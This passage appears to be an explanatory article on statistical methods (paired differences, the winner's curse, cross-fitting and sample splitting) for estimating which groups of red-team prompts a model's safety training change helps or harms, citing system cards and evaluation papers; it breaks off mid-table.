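# Cross-fitting for estimating which groups of red-team prompts a safety change helps or harms

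## Comparing a model before and after a safety change

Developers of AI language models test them with red-team prompts, requests written to draw out harmful answers, such as instructions for getting past a pharmacy's identity checks or a message to frighten a former partner. When a developer changes a model's safety training, it can give the same prompts to the old and new models and count the harmful answers from each. The total may fall even if the change doesn't help with every kind of request. For example, a change can work well on requests about fraud but have no effect on requests about extremism, or make the answers to them worse. Cross-fitting is a statistical method for estimating the effect on such groups of prompts when the developer used the results to choose which groups to examine. It comes from causal machine learning, which uses prediction algorithms to estimate the effects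 of treatments and policies, and often to identify which people a treatment helps.

Here, a *safety change* is a change in training that turns the old model into the new one. A judge, usually another language model applying a written policy, reads each answer from the two models and gives it a harm score of 1 if it judges the answer harmful and 0 if not. The judge is sometimes wrong, and the harm score records its verdict even then. The *harmful rate* is the share of responses to red-team prompts that the judge marks as harmful.

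A safety change can hurt by raising the harmful rate on some kind of prompt or by making the model refuse harmless requests. A test made up only of harmful requests misses the second problem, and a model that refused everything would get the top score, as Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out. The safety index in that article therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes the group's BioTIER benchmark, which has separate scores for refusing hazardous prompts and for answering benign ones. The benchmark has 542 biology prompts in three tiers of risk.

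Separate scores for harmful answers and needless refusals are more useful for judging a safety change, because the two can move independently. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests but gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The arithmetic below is for harmful answers, but it works equally well for harmless prompts if the judge scores each needless refusal as 1.

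### Paired differences and subgroup effects

Write $Y_i^{\text{old}}$ for the old model's harm score on prompt $i$ and $Y_i^{\text{new}}$ for the new model's. The *paired difference* is

$$D_i = Y_i^{\text{old}} - Y_i^{\text{new}}.$$

If each model answers a prompt once, $D_i$ is 1 when only the old model gave a harmful answer, −1 when only the new model did, and 0 when the two models got the same verdict. Positive values mean the change helped. If each model answers a prompt several times, the harm score becomes the share of harmful answers, and $D_i$ can fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

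The *subgroup effect* is the average paired difference over a defined group of prompts. For a group $G$ containing $n_G$ prompts, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau}_G = \frac{1}{n_G}\sum_{i \in G} D_i.$$

A group might contain 30 prompts about fraud, with one answer from each model to each prompt. If five prompts have $D_i = 1$, two have $D_i = -1$ and the other 23 have $D_i = 0$, the estimated effect is $(5 - 2)/30$, a drop of ten percentage points in the harmful rate. The group might be a *preset category*, which someone fixed before seeing any results, such as a harm category in the benchmark's list, or a *learned subgroup*, which someone defined by looking at the results, such as "fraud prompts longer than 200 words that mention a bank".

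Subtracting prompt by prompt gives the same average difference as subtracting one model's overall rate from the other's, but with more precision, because pairing removes the variation from prompts that are hard or easy for both models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third, using the same scores, when both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a correlation of 0.5 and contain no randomness from the answers.

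### Potential outcomes

The terms "treatment" and "effect" come from a statistical framework called potential outcomes. In a drug trial, each patient has two potential outcomes: their health after taking the drug and their health after not taking it. The drug's effect on that patient is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe this difference, because a patient who takes the drug cannot also go without it. Trials instead assign the drug at random and compare average outcomes between the groups. This doesn't reveal individual effects, so methods for finding subgroups of patients have to estimate each patient's unobserved outcome.

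In a comparison of language models, the prompt takes the place of the patient, and both models can answer it. The developer therefore sees both outcomes for every prompt, and doesn't need to assign prompts at random or worry that the old model got the harder ones.

One difficulty remains: a model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it harmfully on the next. Let $p_i^{\text{old}}$ and $p_i^{\text{new}}$ be the old and new models' probabilities of answering prompt $i$ harmfully. The true effect on that prompt is $\tau_i = p_i^{\text{old}} - p_i^{\text{new}}$, and $D_i$ is a noisy estimate of it. This noise is much easier to deal with than a missing outcome, because the developer can rerun the prompt from a fresh start as many times as the budget allows.

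The two models must also differ only in safety training for the paired differences to measure the effect of the safety change. If the new model also has a new architecture and new training data, the paired differences measure the combined effect of all three changes.

### Two targets and two sources of noise

A subgroup effect can refer to two different quantities. The *fixed-set target* is the true effect on exactly the prompts in the evaluation:

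$$\tau_G^{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n_G}\sum_{i \in G}\tau_i.$$

The *wider-population target* is the true effect on the larger population of prompts that the evaluation is meant to represent, $\tau_G^{\text{wide}} = \mathbb{E}[\tau_i \mid i \in G]$, where the average is now over all prompts of that kind that could have been in the set. A team checking that a patch closed 300 known attacks wants the first target, but a team deciding whether to release a model to the public wants the wider-population target, since users will write prompts that nobody has tested.

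The choice matters because the targets come with different noise. Miller treats evaluation questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" and splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. For paired differences on independently drawn prompts, with $K$ answers per prompt from each model, the split is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\tau}_G) = \frac{1}{n_G}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{K}\right).$$

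Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effects $\tau_i$ across prompts, and the two $\sigma^2$ terms are each model's variance in harm score between answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For the fixed-set target, $\omega^2$ drops out because the prompts are fixed and only the answers are random.

Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. One of Miller's worked examples calculates the smallest difference between two models that an evaluation with 198 questions would detect 80% of the time. That difference is 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question from each model, and 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of answers would only reduce it to about 6.6, and reducing it further would require more questions. This limit doesn't apply if the analyst cares only about those 198 questions.

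Neither term covers changes in a model after its release. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering benign biology prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%. A developer who tested the old model in October and the new one in November could mistake such a jump for an effect of the safety change. Testing fixed versions of both models in the same period avoids the problem.

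### OpenAI's comparison of refusals and safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways in which OpenAI has trained models to handle dangerous requests. Refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent, then either comply fully or refuse. This can be brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full technical answer to a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Safe-completion training judges the model's answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, while a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still get a high reward.

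The team made the comparison twice. In the controlled version, the two models shared an architecture and training recipe and differed only in the type of safety training, so the paired differences isolate the effect of the safety change. The other version compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two released products that differ in many other ways. The prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic. Each model answered every prompt four times, and an automated judge marked each answer safe or unsafe under the policy for its category.

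Illicit behavior, which includes cybercrime and biological weapons, made up 67.13% of the prompts, compared with 13.65% for hate, 9.81% for sensitive information and 9.41% for erotic content. There were roughly 6,000 illicit prompts and 850 erotic ones. The overall average therefore mostly reflects illicit behavior. A ten-point improvement on erotic content would move it by less than one point. The smaller categories also give noisier estimates. If the paired differences vary as much for erotic content as for illicit behavior, the standard error for erotic content is about 2.7 times as large.

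In the controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that safe-completion training improved safety or left it about the same in most categories, with larger gains on illicit prompts with unclear intent and hate prompts with malicious intent. Safety fell slightly on malicious illicit prompts, though the team thought these failures were probably less severe. A harm score of 0 or 1 does not capture that difference in severity. In the comparison of released products, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in every category and at every level of intent, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

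The paper reports less about uncertainty where the groups are smaller. The charts by intent show standard errors, but the caption to the chart by category and intent, which divides the prompts into twelve cells, doesn't mention any. Most dual-use prompts were in the illicit category, so the dual-use cells for the other three categories must be small. For a separate human evaluation, the paper compares average safety ratings with Welch's t-test, which treats the two models' ratings as independent samples even though reviewers saw both answers to the same prompt side by side.

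### Results by category in recent system cards

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, often break results down in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update card from August compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT. Each score is the share of answers that the judge did not mark unsafe, so a positive change means the new model did better, as with a paired difference.

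| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.967 | 0.959 | −0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.987 | 0.997 | +1.0 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | −3.7 |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | +1.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | −0.3 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | −6.2 |
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.914 | −5.6 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | −1.7 |

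OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference between the two models in any category except gore and disallowed sexual content. It gives no confidence intervals or prompt counts. Across the six models in its full table, though, the extremism scores are always 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which is what three, four or five harmful answers out of 53 would produce. If there were 53 prompts, the drop on extremism amounts to two extra harmful answers. The comparison is also between whole models, so even a clear difference would not show what the safety training did.

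The same card illustrates how much the wider-population target depends on the population. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new model's score fell significantly (in the statistical sense), from 0.967 to 0.901. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI builds these tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

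Mixed results like this are common. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score on exploitative sexual content rose from 0.785 to 0.910 between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, while the score on extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

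### An example with no true effects

It is hard to tell from published tables which of these differences are real, because nobody knows the true effects. In an invented example, the true effects are known. Suppose a developer has 300 red-team prompts in ten preset categories of 30, and the old and new models each answer every prompt once. The safety change has no effect, so both models respond harmfully to each prompt with probability 20%. All the answers are independent, and the judge makes no errors.

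Every $\tau_i$ is then zero, so the true effect in each category is zero under both the fixed-set and wider-population targets. Any observed difference is noise from the models' answers. Pairing does not reduce this noise, since no prompt is harder than another. A single paired difference equals 1 with probability 0.16, −1 with probability 0.16 and 0 otherwise, so the average over 30 of them has a standard error of about ten percentage points. One category might easily have eight harmful answers from the old model and four from the new one, an apparent improvement of 13 points.

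The developer picks the category with the largest of the ten estimates and reports that the change worked best there, by that amount. The same 60 answers were therefore used both to choose the category and to measure the effect. They would have given an unbiased estimate if the developer had chosen the category before running either model. But the developer chose it because its answers came out well, which may be partly luck, so the estimate will tend to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

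## How reusing the same prompts exaggerates subgroup effects

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease without knowing how much oil it holds, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It also cites experiments in which groups of three or four bidders made some profit but groups of six or seven lost money. With more bidders, the highest bid is more likely to be a large overestimate. In a red-team evaluation, each category's estimated effect is like a bid, and a developer who reports the largest one is like the auction winner.

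### The size of the error in the running example

In the example that ended the previous section, ten categories have 30 prompts each, and both models answer every prompt harmfully with probability 20%. One harm score then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A paired difference subtracts one independent score from another, so its variance is twice that, 0.32. The standard error for a category is

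$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32}{30}} \approx 0.103,$$

or 10.3 percentage points.

An average of 30 paired differences roughly follows a normal distribution. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is 1.54 on average. So when nothing has changed, the best-looking category still shows a gain of about 1.54 × 10.3 ≈ 16 points on average, and the worst-looking one a loss of about 16. About nine times in ten, at least one category shows an improvement of ten points or more. The second-best category also shows a gain of about 10 points on average, and the third-best about 7.

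Collecting more answers per prompt reduces the false gain here, because all the noise comes from the models' answers. With ten answers per prompt from each model, the standard error falls to 3.3 points and the best category's false gain falls to about 5 points. Adding prompts also helps, but slowly. With one answer per prompt, reducing the false gain to 2 points would take about 1,900 prompts in each category.

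### Why the largest estimate is biased

Each category's estimate is unbiased: over many repetitions of the evaluation, $\hat{\tau}_g$ averages out to the true effect $\tau_g$. Let $\hat{g}$ be whichever category has the largest estimate in a given repetition. Its estimate is at least as large as that of any other category, including the one with the largest true effect. So its average over repetitions can't be below the largest true effect. The true effect in category $\hat{g}$, on the other hand, can't be above the largest true effect. Together,

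$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\tau}_{\hat{g}}] \;\ge\; \max_g \tau_g \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\tau_{\hat{g}}].$$

The left side is the effect the developer reports, on average, and the right side is the true effect in the category the developer picked. The gap between them is the winner's curse. It disappears only if the same category ranks first every time.

Real differences between categories make the gap smaller. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for AI systems that propose several changes to themselves, test each one and keep the best. On average, the measured effect of the best-looking of $K$ candidates overstates its true effect by

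$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ standard normal draws. In the running example $h^2$ is zero, and the formula gives the same 16 points as before. Now suppose the true effects do differ across the ten categories, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then $\sigma$ is 14.4 and $h^2$ is 0.48, so the overstatement is about 11 points. The best-looking category seems to beat the average category by 22 points, but about half of that lead is noise. The developer has still probably found a category where the change works better than average.

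A developer can make the same mistake with only one category, by reporting the result only if the change seems to have helped. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* analyzes a harmful change whose true effect is one standard error below zero. Such a change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the estimate is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. In a 30-prompt category, a change that raised the harmful rate by 10 points would then appear to have lowered it by about 5. The developer need not intend this, and a reader who scans the table in a system card for the biggest number selects in the same way, also without intending to.

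### Unequal categories

Categories in real benchmarks are rarely the same size. Suppose the 300 prompts fall into categories of 90, 60, 40, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10, 6 and 4, and everything else in the example stays the same, so the safety change still has no effect. The table gives each category's standard error and its approximate chance of having the largest of the ten estimates.

| Prompts | Standard error (points) | Chance of largest estimate |
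|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6.0 | 2% |
| 60 | 7.3 | 3% |
| 40 | 8.9 | 4% |
| 30 | 10.3 | 6% |
| 25 | 11.3 | 7% |
| 20 | 12.6 | 8% |
| 15 | 14.6 | 11% |
| 10 | 17.9 | 15% |
| 6 | 23.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 28.3 | 25% |

The two smallest categories contain only ten of the 300 prompts, yet one of them has the largest estimate about 45% of the time, and one has the smallest just as often. In the four-prompt category, changing one answer moves the estimate by 25 points. The category with the largest estimate now shows an average gain of about 25 points instead of 16, although the total number of prompts is the same.

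A fixed cutoff doesn't solve the problem. If the developer highlights every category with a gain of at least 20 points, the four-prompt category qualifies by luck 32% of the time, and the 90-prompt category less than 0.1% of the time. *Decision System Engineering* says that, in general, cutoffs on raw scores admit too many members of the noisier group. Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward the overall average, shifts the selection toward the less noisy group.

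### Searching through combinations of features

Preset categories limit how many groups the developer can choose from, but a developer who looks for learned subgroups has far more options. Suppose each of the 300 prompts has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is longer than 200 words, mentions a bank or includes a role-play, and each feature divides the prompts about evenly. Using one feature at a time gives 20 groups of about 150 prompts. Combining two features gives 180 groups of about 75, and combining three gives 960 groups of about 37.

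If the change has no effect, the largest estimate averages at most about 9 points among the single-feature groups, 18 among the pairs and 30 among the triples. These are upper bounds because they are calculated as if the groups were independent. The groups overlap, so their errors tend to move together, which lowers the expected maximum.

The increase comes from having both more groups and smaller ones. The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of independent groups, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln H}$ for $H$ groups when $H$ is large. Going from 20 groups to 960 multiplies it by about 1.7. The triples are also a quarter of the size of the single-feature groups, which doubles their standard error. A search that keeps adding conditions makes both problems worse.

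The developer also has to count every candidate group, including those left out of the report because they looked unremarkable. Someone who reads through the results until a pattern stands out has also searched across groups, but can't say how many.

### An audit of 14 leaderboards

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse on public leaderboards that rank language models. Their November 2026 audit covered 14 benchmarks from five families, which test skills such as fixing software bugs, handling customer-service requests and following instructions. The audit concerns choosing among models rather than groups of prompts, but the derivation above still applies because a model's score is also an average over prompts, and the leaderboard puts the largest average first.

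The winner's curse is likely to be larger for subgroups, however, than for the models in the audit. Models on a leaderboard answer the same tasks, so a run of easy tasks raises all their scores and has less influence on which model ranks first. Preset categories contain separate prompts, so their errors don't cancel in this way. Most of the 14 benchmarks also have over a hundred tasks per model, while a red-team category may have thirty prompts or fewer.

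To estimate the exaggeration, Xu and colleagues used a form of the bootstrap, a method that imitates fresh samples by drawing repeatedly from the data already collected. From a benchmark with $N$ tasks, they drew $m$ tasks at random with replacement, ranked the models on those tasks, and noted how far the top model's score exceeded its own score on the full benchmark. They did this $B = 5{,}000$ times and averaged:

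$$\hat{b} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\hat{\tau}^{(b)}_{w_b} - \hat{\tau}_{w_b}\right).$$

Here $w_b$ is the top model in draw $b$, $\hat{\tau}^{(b)}_{w_b}$ is its score in that draw, and $\hat{\tau}_{w_b}$ is its score on the full benchmark. The square root adjusts for the extra noise in a smaller draw. The team then subtracted $\hat{b}$ from the leader's published score.

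The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains. It treats the observed gaps between models as real, when small gaps may be noise. Xu and colleagues instead draw $m = N^{0.9}$ tasks from a benchmark of $N$, which is 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500. These smaller draws are noisy enough for nearly tied models to swap ranks, as they would on a new set of tasks.

The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The two largest were on the two benchmarks with 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

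The correction depends on how far ahead the leading model is, as well as on the number of tasks. Two of the customer-service benchmarks have 114 tasks and seven models each, but the correction was 2.20 points for the retail version and 0.18 for the telecom version, where the leader was well ahead. In the paper's two-model simulation, with 500 tasks and a true gap of half a point, the worse model won 43% of the time and the winning score was about 1.2 points too high on average. With a true gap of ten points, the bias was less than 0.01 points.

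To check the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The top-ranked model scored an average of 2.38 points higher on the half used for ranking than on the other half, across benchmarks. The correction reduced this difference to 0.73 points. These figures are larger than those for the full benchmarks partly because each half has fewer tasks.

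The team also ran a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true score. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high before correction, 0.21 after the team's correction, and 0.46 after the ordinary bootstrap. Sample splitting, which chooses the winner on one set of tasks and measures it on another, left a bias of 0.06 points, but its correction varied more.

A developer could adapt this bootstrap to subgroups by resampling prompts within each category, but the theory behind it assumes large samples. In the split-half check, it did worst on the two 50-task benchmarks, leaving 3.2 points of exaggeration on one and subtracting 1.6 points too much on the other. Categories of four to thirty prompts would fit the large-sample assumption even less well.

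### Tuning against the same prompts

A developer can also select among versions of a system. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone tries many instructions or settings for a language model on the same benchmark and reports the best score. In one simulation, every candidate version had the same true accuracy of about 60% and answered 500 questions. The best score was 1.5 points too high on average with three candidates, 3.1 with ten and 4.0 with fifty. When the team compared two equally good systems, one with three candidates and the other with fifty, the system with fifty came out ahead in 94% of the simulated comparisons.

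A developer might train several versions of the new model, test them all on one set of red-team prompts and release the version with the fewest harmful answers. The estimated effect of the safety change on the whole set is then too high as well, even if the developer never looks at a subgroup.

The evidence from real tuning is weaker than the simulation suggests. Zhang and colleagues tuned eleven open-weight models on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The best candidate's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on subject and tuning method. But the reference is a weighted average over all the candidates, and scoring ten points higher gives a candidate only about 10% more weight, so a candidate that really is better will beat the average without any luck. When the team compared each reporting method with its own target on fresh data,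 the best candidate's score was off by 0.22 points on average, about the same as the 0.24 for their proposed method.

The likely reason is that each of the developer's final comparisons in these experiments involved few candidates (at most ten) and many questions (more than 1,000). With that many questions, the score of a model that gets a quarter of them right has a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 10.3 for a category of 30 red-team prompts.

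## Finding subgroups among prompts without leaking the results

A developer can avoid the winner's curse when estimating a subgroup effect by splitting the prompts in two, choosing the group on the *selection part* and measuring its effect on the *estimation part*. This works only if results from the estimation part don't influence the choice of group; if they do, they have leaked. Results include the responses as well as the harm scores, because the judge's verdicts depend on the responses. The prompt text is not a result, since it existed before either model ran and can't reflect luck in the answers.

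### Groups that use only the prompts

Preset categories are defined without using the results. The benchmark's designers may have chosen them after studying how earlier models failed, but that does no harm as long as the designers never saw the answers being compared.

Simple properties of a prompt, such as its length, are also safe if the developer fixes them in advance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a method for finding properties of test questions that are associated with a language model's errors. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties before looking at any errors. If a property needs a cutoff, the cutoff is the median, so a question counts as long if it has more words than the median question. Choosing a cutoff of 200 words because the safety change seemed to work better above it would use the results.

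Clustering can find groups that nobody listed in advance. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The common k-means algorithm then picks $k$ starting points, assigns each prompt to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Clustering doesn't use the harm scores, so the developer can cluster all 300 prompts before dividing them. An analyst can name the clusters by reading the prompts, but not by reading the responses.

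*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) gives stricter advice, recommending that the estimation part of the data be kept out of even the preliminary processing of documents. This matters most when the documents are themselves the outcome of an experiment, such as survey answers. Red-team prompts come before the outcome, so clustering all of them makes the cluster boundaries depend on which prompts are in the set, but not on how either model answered them.

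Fixed definitions don't prevent the winner's curse if the developer uses the results to decide which groups to report. JANUS therefore picks properties with large gaps in error rate on one half of the questions and measures the gaps again on the other half. It also shuffles each property's labels across the questions to estimate how large a gap can arise by chance. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions by looking up codes in linked tables. The three largest gaps shrank from 67, 55 and 44 percentage points on the first half to 48, 42 and 34 on the second, while the three smaller gaps that JANUS selected grew. We would expect this if chance had inflated the largest gaps, but the evidence is weak because the six properties overlap and there was only one split.

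The method also misses many true gaps with so few questions. In simulations with 55 to 80 questions in each half, Repantis and colleagues found that it confirmed a true 10-point gap less than 4% of the time.

### Groups that use the results

A decision tree groups prompts by a series of questions, such as whether a prompt is longer than 200 words and then whether it includes a role-play. To choose the first question, the algorithm calculates the average paired difference on each side of every possible split and keeps the split where the two averages differ most. It then does the same within each side. Although the features come from the prompts, the harm scores determine which features the tree uses, so the developer must build the tree on the selection part. Honest trees split the data automatically, using one part to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects.

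Otherwise, a tree can be misleading. In the running example, with ten yes-or-no features that each divide the prompts in half, the best first split has an average gap of about 12 points between its two sides, entirely due to noise.

Other algorithms search for rules directly. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes one that looks for groups in which two populations, or two models, differ. The paper compares two classifiers on a standard dataset of personal records. The algorithm finds that their error rates differ for people without a PhD whose capital gains are between 2,609 and 95,725. It chose those cutoffs using the classifiers' errors, so the gap measured on the same records will tend to be too large.

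Clustering also uses results if the model's behavior is one of its inputs. *AIA$^{2}$* (2026), which presents a method for improving classifiers on groups where they do badly, combines each example's embedding with the classifier's predictions. It argues that clustering on text alone ignores what the model does, while clustering on predictions alone mixes unrelated inputs. *FailureScope* (2026) gives most weight to which of 18 language models fail on a task, and reports that this is more useful for organizing failures than the task's text.

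Splitting doesn't solve the problem with such clusters, which is that the developer has to know how the models answered a new prompt to assign it to one. Membership in the estimation part therefore depends on the results there. The simplest example is the group of prompts that the old model answered harmfully. In the running example, the new model answers 20% of these harmfully, so the average paired difference is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and a change that did nothing seems to have cut the harmful rate by 80 points. Fresh prompts would give the same result, because the group always consists of prompts on which the old model happened to do badly. The definition of a group must therefore depend only on the prompt, or on separate answers that don't count toward the paired differences.

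A language model or an analyst can also read the responses and describe a pattern, such as "the new model does worse on requests framed as fiction". Reading responses uses results even when harm scores are hidden, so whoever looks for patterns should see only responses from the selection part. Whoever then decides which estimation prompts are "framed as fiction" should see no responses.

Giving a language model more responses doesn't always help it find a pattern. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) made two sets of stories about doctors, with male doctors in 50% of one set and 80% of the other. When given shortened stories, GPT-4o detected the difference with 10, 50 or 100 stories per set but missed it with 150 or 200. Two of the pattern-mining algorithms missed it with 10 stories per set and found it with 50 or more.

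### Smaller decisions that leak results

A developer who clusters only on prompt text can still leak results when choosing the number of clusters. Trying every number from 5 to 20 produces 200 groups in total. If the developer then picks the number that gives the clearest differences in effect, that choice uses the results, even though none of the individual clusterings did. Picking the number that gives the most compact clusters avoids this, because compactness depends only on the text.

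Merging categories has a similar effect. If the developer in the running example merges the best two categories because both "responded well", the average false gain falls from 16 points to about 13, but the usual standard error falls proportionally more, from 10.3 to 7.3. The evidence therefore looks stronger than it did for the best category alone.

Rewording a definition can bias an estimate more with fewer prompts. Suppose that in a category of 30 fraud prompts, six have a paired difference of 1, four have −1 and the rest have 0. The estimated effect is about 7 points. The developer notices that two of the four bad results came from prompts about tax, decides that tax evasion isn't fraud, and narrows the definition. The estimate rises to $(6-2)/28$, or about 14 points. The new definition may well be better, but the developer would have been less likely to think of it if those two results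 had been good.

Egami and colleagues point out that good text analysis normally involves revising categories repeatedly, and that people easily justify a pattern once they have seen it. Their rule is to use the estimation part only once. A developer who looks at it, changes a definition and looks again has turned it into more data for selecting groups. Giving an AI assistant the complete results file and asking it to suggest groups also breaks the rule.

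### Discovering outcomes in text

Social scientists have dealt with this problem in experiments where people respond in writing. Researchers need a rule for turning each document into a category or a score, which Egami and colleagues call a codebook function. They usually develop it by reading documents. If they then use the same documents for the estimate, they may mistake noise for an effect.

A second problem is that the quantity being estimated changes with the data. In an example from the paper, two people would write about taxes without the treatment and candidates' morals with it. Two others would write about immigration without it and polarization with it. If the first two get the treatment, the researcher sees only morals and immigration, and builds categories for them. Under another random assignment, all four topics appear and the categories differ, so it is unclear what the estimate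 should equal on average. Learned subgroups have the same problem, because rerunning both models could lead the analyst to define a different group.

Egami and colleagues recommend developing the rule on one random part of the documents and applying it to the rest. The first part can also include extra documents that don't represent the population. A developer could search for patterns in results from older red-team prompts, leaving more of the new prompts for estimation.

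In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) use a language model for the discovery step. They argue that splitting the data is necessary but not sufficient, because the model may still score the documents wrongly. If it counts boats as cars, held-out data can show that two groups of texts differ, but not that they differ in how much they discuss cars.

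Their demonstration used 200 econometrics abstracts, which a team member had sorted by whether they matched that person's research interests. Gemini 1.5 Pro read half of the abstracts with their group labels and proposed five themes, each with a scale from 0 to 3. A different team member then scored the other half. For two of the themes, the table shows the average score of the matching abstracts minus that of the rest.

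| Theme | Model's scores, first half | Model's scores, held-out half | Human scores, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 1.95 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| Microeconomic context | 0.64 | 0.17 | −0.34 |

Both gaps shrank on the held-out abstracts, as expected from overfitting. For microeconomic context, the difference also changed direction with human scores, which splitting the data alone would not have revealed. The same could happen if a language model sorts held-out prompts into a group called "fraud", because the estimate would apply to the prompts the model put there, whether or not they were about fraud.

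Modarressi and colleagues let researchers drop, add or reword themes before validation, as long as they haven't seen any of the held-out half. They suggest that a third party keep the held-out data until the researchers commit to a list of themes. Fixing the whole procedure in advance would be less useful, because a language model can produce different themes from the same documents each time it runs.

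### Pope and colleagues' pipeline for comparing two models

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) applies this separation to a model before and after a change. Its pipeline produces written hypotheses about how the two models' responses differ.

The pipeline starts with groups of prompts. Persona comes with 135 ready-made categories of statements about goals, beliefs and personality. The team made other groups by clustering the embeddings of prompts from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and BOLD, whose prompts are the openings of Wikipedia sentences. None of these groupings depends on the results.

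Both models answer the prompts, and the team splits each group into two sets by prompt, so that all answers to one prompt stay together. Reworded versions of a request could still end up in both sets. GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model in the first set and writes a hypothesis of up to 100 words. Another language model then uses the hypothesis to score how well a response to a held-out prompt fits the first model. It sees the prompt and response but isn't told which model wrote the response. Each hypothesis gets 80 to 400 of these scores.

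The team summarizes the judgments as an AUC, the probability that a random response from the first model scores higher than a random response from the second. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis is no better than guessing. A rank test gives each hypothesis a p-value, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure decides which ones pass. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which

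$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05,$$

and accepts the hypotheses up to that rank. The aim is to keep the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted hypotheses that are false, at or below 5%. With 135 hypotheses, a single finding on its own would need a p-value below about 0.0004.

To test the pipeline on known differences, the team told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a narcissist or a believer in Taoism. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas, using prompts about the other 35 to look for the persona. Nearly every group of prompts produced a hypothesis that passed, with an average AUC of 0.94. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, but on average only 65% of the groups produced a hypothesis that identified it. The other groups' hypotheses mostly described related but vaguer traits, so a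 hypothesis can pass the test without identifying the actual change.

The team then studied three real changes. Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing altered ten facts in Llama 3 8B, and unlearning was meant to remove Llama 2 7B's knowledge of Harry Potter. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

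| Change | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
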